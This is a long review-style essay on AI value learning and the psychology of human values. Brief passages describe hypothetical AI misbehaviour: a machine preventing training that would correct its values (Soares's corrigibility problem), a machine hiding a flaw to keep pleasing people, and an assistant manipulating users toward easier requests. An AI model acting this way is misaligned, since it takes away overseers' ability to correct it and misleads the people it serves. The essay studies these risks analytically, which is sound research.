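Simulated people can seriously mislead a value learner if they agree with each other more than real people do. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer A to B, but 99 out of 100 simulated people do. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, the learner should infer that A is better by about 0.85, but it will infer about 4.6. The model predicted the majority correctly, but the learner's estimate is more than five times too large and implies that almost nobody prefers B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey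 of the field, reports this pattern for the Moral Machine. Larger models make the same choices as most people, but they do so almost without exception, whereas people are divided.

Wu and Piper found something similar in the morals that people and models drew from stories. On average, a moral from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 was more similar to a person's moral than two people's morals were to each other. A model can achieve this by staying near the middle of the range of people's answers. But the models' morals varied less between languages than people's did. That variation mattered to readers, who tended to prefer morals from their own culture when choosing between ones that people had written.

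Models' predictions are often worse outside the West. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that describing a group in the prompt reduces the errors for non-Western opinion but doesn't remove them. The errors in models' answers to the World Values Survey also vary by topic, according to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), so a developer can't correct them all with one adjustment. Predictions can also be poor for small groups within a country. Futurism reports that the pollster G. Elliott Morris, in his own test, found errors of at least several percentage points for the whole population, and errors so large for subgroups that he didn't trust the simulations to represent them at all.

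Simulated people's opinions also correlate differently from those of real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which neither describing people in the prompt nor further training reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. Schwartz's circle is a pattern in correlations of this kind. A designer who used simulated people to learn which values go together could therefore get the structure wrong even if every average answer was right.

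### Do models act on the values they state?

People often say they value something and then act differently, which psychologists call the value-action gap. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) looked for the same gap in seven language models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, and tested 56 of Schwartz's specific values in each combination. They first asked each model whether it agreed with a value. In a separate task, they had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. In a case about work in India, for example, a model disagreed with the value "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team and hold everyone to its own timelines.

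The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues emphasise an "alignment rate" of 0.18 to 0.56, which makes the gap look much larger. But this rate excludes every case in which a model agreed with a value and chose the matching action, which is what usually happened. Models gave the favourable answer about 70% to 80% of the time. At those rates, unrelated answers would have conflicted in 32% to 42% of cases, so the models' stated values did help to predict their choices.

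Some of the conflicts may also come from errors in the test. A language model wrote the actions, and people from the relevant cultures judged only 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct. Such errors may not explain why several models had lower alignment rates for African and Asian countries. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 55 people, using a value questionnaire and everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation between the values they stated and the values their choices expressed was 0.3 for models and 0.4 for people, so models were only slightly less consistent than people by this measure. The larger difference was that the ten models, half of them American and half Chinese, made almost identical choices. Correlations between models were close to 1, while those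 between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

More reasoning doesn't seem to close the gap between a model's stated values and its replies. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the two still differed when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished reply helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. A model's good description of human values is weak evidence that it will act on them, so developers have to test what it does.

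### Knowing and caring

Many older arguments about AI risk stressed how complicated human values are. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He divided the problem into writing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting a machine to care about maximising that function. He thought MIRI had expected both to be hard. In his view, GPT-4 was close to solving the first, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether it was good. He considered a model that answers such questions more useful than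 one that only understands human values, since the latter might lie or stay silent. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to prefer what people value, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because training is less likely to hit a complicated target by chance. But if a model can already judge outcomes, the target might be very simple to specify, since a program could query the model about what is good. One critic answered that a program could also phone a random person and ask them, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment.

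Nate Soares, also of MIRI, added that a function must both answer ethical questions as well as a person and keep working when a powerful machine searches for the outcomes the function scores highest, including outcomes that only look good. The happy-face recogniser in his earlier paper failed in this way. A language model could too. GPT-4o-mini mistakenly gave nearly the highest possible rating to someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children, and a machine that maximised its ratings might recommend doing that.

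A year later, Barnett still held that language models usually do what people mean, whereas many theorists around 2015 had expected machines to pursue badly specified goals literally. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that a model can know what honesty means without being honest, but that learning such concepts early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives.

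Barnett is right that GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions, and the people who replied to him don't dispute this. It weakens the argument for giving machines hand-written lists of common human values. But the replies give a reason to keep studying people's judgements of unusual cases, where training data are scarce and a model's mistakes would matter most.

Predicting what people value also doesn't settle which values should count. A model that had learned the Moral Machine data perfectly would predict both that visitors tend to save high-status people and that most say status shouldn't matter. A designer would still have to decide whether a car should follow the visitors' choices or their stated view.

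### Learners that group things as people do

Research on people can help a machine learn values even when that research doesn't measure what anyone values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied whether a machine learns values better if it judges similarity the way people do. If someone scolds a robot for stealing candy, the robot should also become less likely to steal a purse, but this will happen only if it treats the two thefts as similar.

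Their theory concerns a learner that predicts the score of a new action from its similarity to actions people have already scored. In the simplest case, it has seen two actions with scores y₁ and y₂, and the new action is equally similar to both:

predicted score = s_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s_old)

Here s_new is the similarity between the new action and each old one, and s_old is the similarity between the two old ones. If the old actions scored −1 and −2, s_new is 0.6 and s_old is 0.5, the prediction is −1.2. A learner that underestimates s_new by 0.3 predicts −0.6, so the new action seems only half as bad. Underestimating s_old by the same amount gives −1.5, a smaller error. Wynn and colleagues showed that predictions get worse as the learner's similarity judgements differ more from people's, and that mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones do more harm than mistakes about how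 old actions relate to each other.

The researchers tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers then built about 20 learners, each using a different language model's similarity judgements. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of ten actions and received a score based on people's ratings. It practised on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

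Learners whose similarity judgements were closer to people's earned higher scores and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment for ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness, and got broadly the same result. The exception was how difficult people found an action. More human-like similarity judgements didn't significantly help with new actions there, and they suspect this is because difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. Human-like similarity judgements don't help with every task, since they were not the best guide in a control experiment that rewarded longer descriptions.

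The language models differed in many ways besides their similarity judgements, so this comparison can't show that similarity caused the improvement. Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which they changed only the similarity judgements, and performance fell as expected. But they had calculated the correct similarities from the moral scores themselves, which gave the learner a lot of information about those scores. The human ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and all 50 actions came from one category of an existing ethics dataset. Still, the result suggests a practical use for psychology. Human similarity judgements could constrain how a learner generalises from feedback, and they might help developers choose between models before any of them does harm.

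### Checking a model's picture of people

Schröder and colleagues want researchers to validate language models against human answers in every new application. Simulated answers can help researchers decide which questions are worth asking, though they seem unnecessary once the human answers have been collected. Gallup, the polling company, sees a use for simulated answers in testing draft questions and says it will never present them as human ones. Pew Research Center doesn't simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

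A developer who relies on a model to predict what people value could copy Bafna and colleagues' design by recording the model's predictions before asking real people. The comparison should include the spread of answers and the differences between groups, because a model can get the averages right but still get these wrong. Comparing one half of the human answers with the other would help show whether a poor match comes from the model or from noise in the survey.

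The check also has to include enough people from small groups. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a religious minority would accept a decision. Checking that figure to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 people from that minority. If the minority is 5% of the population, an ordinary national survey of 1,000 people will include only about 50 of its members, and the margin of error will be about 13 points. So developers would have to recruit members of such groups deliberately.

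## How far can findings and formal theory be carried over to each other?

Knowing what people value doesn't settle whether a machine should act on those values as they are, on improved versions of them, or on something else. Researchers also disagree about whether to begin with facts about people or with theory that would hold for any learner. In *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, Turchin and Denkenberger compared what 22 authors had written by early 2019. Some of the theories were general enough to apply to any mind, and others depended on human psychology. Turchin and Denkenberger warned that the general theories may still contain hidden assumptions about people, such as that their values are stable and consistent.

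### Starting with the findings

Psychologists who would start with the findings argue that how a value carries over to new situations depends on what kind of value it is. Suppose three guests turn down a beef stew. One dislikes the taste, one is allergic to beef, and one is a Hindu who never eats it. A learner that records only how strongly people avoid things might store the same number for all three, which won't help it decide whether to serve a soup made with a spoonful of beef stock. The guest who dislikes beef wouldn't notice, the allergic guest might end up in hospital, and the Hindu guest would object even if nobody ever found out. The guest who dislikes beef might also eat the stew for $20, while the Hindu guest might be insulted by the offer.

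Reflexes, social norms, ambitions and political ideals differ in similar ways. For instance, people have little reason to lie about how they like their eggs, but plenty of reason to overstate how much they give to charity. A learner should therefore trust what they say about eggs more than what they say about charity.

A single utility function can represent all these values unless one is a strictly absolute taboo, although supporters sometimes conclude that none can. As with regret in Allais's choices, a theorist can describe outcomes in more detail and give "eats beef stock unknowingly" its own very low utility. A strictly absolute taboo violates the axioms because no amount of anything else could outweigh it.

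*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward function that scores one moment at a time can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because that depends on what the person said earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express it. The main difficulty is learning such a function, because it can fit any behaviour, for example by scoring whatever the person did at 1 and everything else at 0. Knowing which kinds of value people have would help a learner rule out functions like this.

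A sceptic can reply that a powerful learner would discover the kinds of value from the record of what people have said and done. Language models make this objection much more convincing than it used to be, since most of them could explain why the Hindu guest would mind the stock. But developers would still need a list of kinds to check the learner's work. A system that handles tastes in food well might fail on religious rules, and nobody would notice without testing for it. If the sceptic is right, the findings matter more for testing a learner than for building one. There is little direct experimental evidence either way. The closest is Wynn and colleagues' result that learners do better when they judge similarity as people do, but it didn't involve kinds of value.

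Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a formal model that has room for such findings. In it, a person first judges the options separately by each value, then weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and finally acts on the result. They might do the weighing by adding up weighted scores or by always putting one value first, as the Hindu guest does at dinner. The weighing can also change with the situation or leave some options unranked. The proposal is a plan for research, and a learner would have to infer much more from each choice than it does under the logistic rule.

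### Starting with the structure

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), researchers at MIRI, took the opposite approach. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they argued that when mistakes could kill people, some theory has to come before the design. They compared the situation with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too big to search, but without that idea it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut works. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of the ideal solution for machines that pursue goals in the real world.

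A problem that Soares described illustrates why some of this work needn't wait for facts about values. Suppose a machine has mistakenly learned to value smiling dolls and foresees that more training will correct the mistake. It could make 1,000 dolls if left alone but would make only 10 after the correction, so by its current values it should prevent the training. Any other mistaken value would create the same incentive. A machine without this incentive is *corrigible*, and a general method for building one would be useful whatever people care about. Soares knew of no complete proposal for such a method.

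The other problem arises when a machine's model of the world changes. Suppose programmers give a machine the goal of making diamonds, and it measures success by counting carbon atoms bonded to four others. The machine then adopts a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't work out that six protons in a nucleus make a carbon atom, it will rate almost every outcome as equally worthless. Its behaviour will then depend on the tiny probability that its old physics was right.

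The chess comparison is weaker because Shannon knew what checkmate was, and value learning has no equivalent. Soares and Fallenstein themselves list a definition of checkmate among the things a chess programmer needs. Formal results can also depend on facts the theory doesn't supply, as the off-switch result depends on how often people err. Defenders can answer that the theory at least showed that the error rate was worth measuring. Soares also turned to psychology in places. He suggested studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, to help a machine notice which questions its training data leave open.

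Findings about people can also suggest new structures for machines. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for carrying out an easy request and 6 for a hard one, and tries to maximize its total. It gains 4 points whenever it persuades its user to replace a hard request with an easy one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by giving the assistant incomplete preferences, like those of the woman who couldn't rank teaching against pottery. The assistant would prefer some ways of handling a given series of requests to others, but have no preference between different series. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on machines that don't resist shutdown, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to build it in at scale.

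MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024 because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. That judgement was about the pace of AI and doesn't show that its technical approach was mistaken.

### From "is" to "ought"

Findings and theorems are both limited by the fact that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. If a survey finds that most people would tell a white lie, it doesn't follow that a machine should. This is the modern form of a point made by the philosopher David Hume, who remarked in 1740 that writers on morality often move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step.

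*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applies this to value learning. A designer could close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, but the paper calls this premise self-defeating because people don't want to have all the values they see in others. The objection succeeds against that premise, but a designer could choose a better one, for example that machines ought to help people get what they would still want after learning the relevant facts. Hume's point implies only that someone has to state and defend the premise. A more intelligent machine would still need one, because an accurate model of the world and excellent planning don't give a machine a framework for moral reasoning, as an essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) notes.

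Once people have agreed on a goal, facts can still rule out a proposal, as when a method needs stable answers and people don't give them. Facts can also show that a preference rests on an error. Someone with a cold may ask for antibiotics because she thinks they will cure it. Since antibiotics don't work on viruses, her goal of getting well gives her a reason to refuse them. Armstrong's normative assumptions are a response to the same gap between is and ought.

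Arguments from evolution are harder to classify. People's special concern for their relatives probably evolved because it helped their genes to spread, and it would have evolved whether or not relatives really matter more. Some philosophers conclude that this concern for relatives is no evidence that they matter more. But that conclusion requires a premise about what counts as good evidence, which biology doesn't supply either. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such reasoning restricts which solutions to alignment are acceptable and makes the problem itself harder to state. A designer who accepted the philosophers' conclusion might also build a machine that gives less weight to families than nearly everyone wants.

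In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes the technical question of how to get a machine to follow a set of values from the normative question of which values those should be. He argues that the two questions affect each other. For example, a method that adds up rewards is better suited to a morality that adds up benefits than to one based on rights. He recommends looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of trying to find the true moral principles.

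LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that calling a question normative provides no way to answer it. He compares a machine to an employee acting for an employer. Even an employee who shares the employer's goals can fail to serve them if the employer can't see what the employee is doing, and a machine usually acts for several people who want different things. He would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, and leave the answers to institutions that the affected people can challenge. LaCroix is right that the label doesn't answer the question, but the label is still useful because it makes survey results harder to present as moral conclusions.

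### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, treat the psychological findings as a reason not to aim at people's actual preferences. In one experiment they cite, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had originally picked wasn't smiling.

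The same research group later found the effect with jam and with political opinions. Muehlhauser and Helm also report that a smell too faint to notice changes people's moral judgements, but later experiments failed to support this finding from the disgust research.

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will enforce any moral theory to the letter. If someone tells the genie to satisfy as many human desires as possible, its easiest course may be to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. But people also have desires about their desires. For example, a woman may want cake and wish she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore recommend *ideal preferences*, the preferences people would have if they knew more and could shape their own desires.

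The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004). It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, limited to the wishes different people would then share. This would leave room for moral progress, because the machine wouldn't be stuck with the values people held when its designers built it.

It isn't clear that people have a single set of ideal preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm ask which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, how far those values would converge and whether a machine could compute the answer. Extrapolating preferences isn't neutral either. They suggest that a Christian and a Muslim might come to want more similar things if both learned that their god doesn't exist, but many believers would deny that this counts as being better informed.

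A defender can reply that the machine would rely on what is true rather than on what its designers believe, and would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it would do very little if they rarely agreed. A more modest version would correct only errors that people can recognise once someone points them out, such as the mistake about antibiotics. That version is much easier to defend but leaves more disagreements unresolved.

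Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that neuroscience would help. The brain seems to have one system that evaluates actions by thinking ahead and another that repeats whatever worked before. If the first is more consistent, researchers might find something like a hidden utility function in it. But preferring that system is a normative assumption too. For example, someone who phones her mother every Sunday out of habit may value the habit more than anything she has planned.

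### Leaving the question to the machine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the question of what a machine should value is too difficult to answer in advance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he observed that people have been wrong about ethics before and probably still are. He proposed *indirect normativity*, which means giving a machine a procedure or standard for finding out what to value. Extrapolated volition is one such standard. Another is to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right.

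The reference page *Value learning* describes an illustration by Bostrom in which someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope and tells a machine to realise whatever the paper describes. The machine doesn't know what the values are, but it has a reason to find out, and its guesses can improve as it learns about the person who wrote them.

Christiano's proposal is less ambitious. He counts a machine as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. A machine that buys apples because it thinks she likes them is aligned in this sense, even if she prefers oranges, and it can ask her when it is unsure. This is attractive because good human assistants don't need a theory of value either. They know that their employer wants honest reports and the final say, and they learn more specific preferences, such as oranges over apples, later.

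Soares and Fallenstein had already objected that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. Someone who understands probability theory could reasonably ask a machine for a faster way to approximate it, but someone who doesn't could only ask the machine for good ways to revise its confidence in claims, and would have trouble judging the answer. The instruction to "find out what is right" is even vaguer. Soares adds that understanding an intention doesn't make a machine adopt it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

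Christiano replies that the starting point doesn't have to be perfect. A machine that roughly wants to help would also want to help people find and correct its faults, so it should become more helpful over time. This seems plausible for faults such as the apples. It seems much less plausible for a machine that has learned to please people instead of helping them, because it would have a reason to hide the fault.

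Designers who let a machine learn what people want can specify less in advance, since the machine can find out for itself whether someone likes oranges. They still need to constrain how it interprets people's answers. A machine that asks questions has to account for how much the wording affects the answers, and for when a "yes" expresses a real wish.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target altogether. They want a machine to follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. Smart and colleagues used this critique as the framework for a review, which found that most alignment papers use preferences as a stand-in for values.

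They point out that RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers usually ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they personally want, so the comparisons are evidence about a standard for assistants rather than about the annotators' own goals. They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what its user wants and refuses to harm others for her. If she can't choose between teaching and pottery, it helps her understand the two jobs without pretending to know which is better.

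Their main rival is the proposal to add up everyone's preferences, which has a theorem behind it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that every person's preferences, and those of whoever decides for them, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If the decision-maker also prefers one option to another whenever everybody else does, then its utility function must have the form

U(x) = w₁ × U₁(x) + w₂ × U₂(x) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(x)

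where Uᵢ is person i's utility function and wᵢ is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and people with incomplete preferences don't meet its conditions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that researchers can add up answers without considering why the question was asked. Suppose most users say they'd enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers is a reasonable way to measure enjoyment, but when deciding whether to build the model, it may be fairer to let copyright holders veto it. People can also agree on a rule like this without agreeing on how good every possible outcome is.

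But people may disagree even about norms. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also seeks a basis for alignment in a social contract, points out that moral philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and medical ethicists have no shared list of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people who disagree can often use separate systems, as long as these don't harm anyone else. Where a shared rule is unavoidable, they suggest that a machine could follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated. This second proposal brings back much of the difficulty with ideal preferences, since somebody has to predict what people would accept and decide which conditions make the negotiation fair.

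Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, worry more about agreements that people do reach. If everyone negotiating tolerates bribery, they may agree on an assistant that helps its users pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead require every system to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, and leave only the remaining choices to local values.

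Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have a reply here, because they favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject, and someone who loses a job to a briber's nephew could reasonably object. But this reply depends mostly on what counts as reasonable, much as Kazeev and Phan's proposal depends on their choice of limits. Both proposals make the normative premise easy to see, which is an advantage over methods that leave it implicit in a reward function.

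### When people have learned to want less

People who live with deprivation sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made these *adaptive preferences* a standard objection to judging people's lives by whether they get what they want. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) raises the same objection to training AI systems on preferences.

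Sen cites a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although Sen considered widows the more deprived group. If a machine sent a doctor to everyone who reported poor health, and there were equal numbers of widows and widowers, about 95% of the visits would go to men.

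Research on people can detect part of the problem. Medical examinations could show whether the widows were really healthier. King and colleagues' method of having everyone rate the same fictional people could show whether widows set a higher bar for calling someone ill. If they did, their answers would be inaccurate reports of their health, and correcting those answers would respect what the widows wanted. But a widow might know she was ill and still not want a doctor because she had come to think a widow shouldn't be a burden, and no examination can show that this preference is wrong.

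Formal theory doesn't help with that widow, because her preferences may satisfy every axiom. Preferring treatment would be no more rational in the formal sense.

Idealising a woman's preferences works if she has a false belief, for instance that nobody can treat her illness. If she already knows the facts, the designer has to imagine her with a different upbringing and then explain why the imagined woman's preferences count for more than the real woman's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that preferences adapted to an oppressive environment aren't better informed than the old ones, and that a machine simply serving them may be serving the oppression.

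If a machine that only tries to help takes the widow at her word, it leaves her ill. If it keeps raising the subject until she agrees to see a doctor, it has changed her preference, and it needs a standard for telling persuasion from pressure. Bostrom's machine might discover the right standard, but its designers would first have to specify what it was looking for.

The norms of a role handle adapted preferences best. A good nurse offers every patient the same examination, whether or not they complain, and lets them refuse it. She doesn't need a theory of the widow's true preferences to do this. However, people with adapted preferences also help negotiate norms. Someone who has learned to ask for little may settle for little, so an agreement could reproduce the deprivation even if everyone accepted it freely. To prevent this, the organisers would need a minimum that doesn't depend on what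 people ask for, which only a normative premise can supply. Recording people's reasons along with their preferences, as Li suggests, would at least help to show where such a minimum matters, since "I don't need a doctor" and "a widow shouldn't ask for one" call for different responses.

### How children work out what others want

Psychologists have also borrowed from formal theory. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand one another by *inverse planning*. An observer assumes that someone is acting fairly efficiently to reach a goal, then works backwards from the actions to the goal. The calculation is essentially Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, used here as a theory of how people infer goals. When adults watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged where it was heading, the model's probabilities closely matched their answers.

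The theory also explains how people can infer that someone wants something that isn't there. In a later experiment, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which hadn't come that day. The model makes the same inference, because the detour would have been pointless if he had liked Korean food best.

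Young children make inferences that fit the theory. Tamar Kushnir and colleagues (2010) had preschoolers watch a puppet take five toys of one kind from a box. The children were more likely to conclude that the puppet preferred that kind when those toys made up 18% of the box than when they made up all of it.

A calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose one puppet picks toys at random and another picks its favourite kind 90% of the time when it has a choice. If 18% of the toys are of that kind, the puppet with a favourite is (0.9 / 0.18)⁵ = 3,125 times as likely to pick five in a row. If half are, it is only about 19 times as likely. If all are, both puppets must pick the same kind, so their picks are no evidence of a preference. Christopher Lucas and colleagues (2014) showed that a model related to the logistic rule, which economists use to study shoppers, accounts for several results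 of this kind.

Even infants seem to take effort into account. Shari Liu and colleagues (2017) showed ten-month-olds an animated character that would jump a higher barrier to reach one target than another. The infants then looked longer when the character chose the target it had worked less hard for, which suggests that the choice surprised them.

These experiments suggest how people get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Children seem to start by assuming that others act fairly efficiently to get what they want, instead of considering every possible planner, and a designer could give a learner the same assumption. The experiments don't show that children calculate probabilities, because a simpler rule of thumb might produce the same answers.

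A value-learning system would have to allow for people's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Suppose a player in a maze wastes her only key on the wrong door and then walks up to a locked gem. A learner that assumes perfect planning may infer that she never wanted the gem, while one that assumes she plans only a few steps ahead can recognise a failed attempt to get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that assuming resource rationality may avoid the theorem, which a preference for simplicity does not. If it does, that is because it rules out in advance that people pursue the opposite of what they want, which is itself a normative assumption, though a well-supported one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* relies on the same family of models in its proposal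 to infer some values from others.

Separating how much people want something from how hard it is to get would also help with the widows. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2015) found that five- and six-year-olds can do this. If a puppet takes crackers when both snacks are within easy reach, but cookies when the crackers are on a high shelf, children say that it likes crackers better. A learner that reasoned this way would consider that a widow who never calls a doctor might want one but lack the money or feel too ashamed to call. It could test this by offering a free and private visit. If she still refused, it would have to rely on a norm about what to offer people who refuse.
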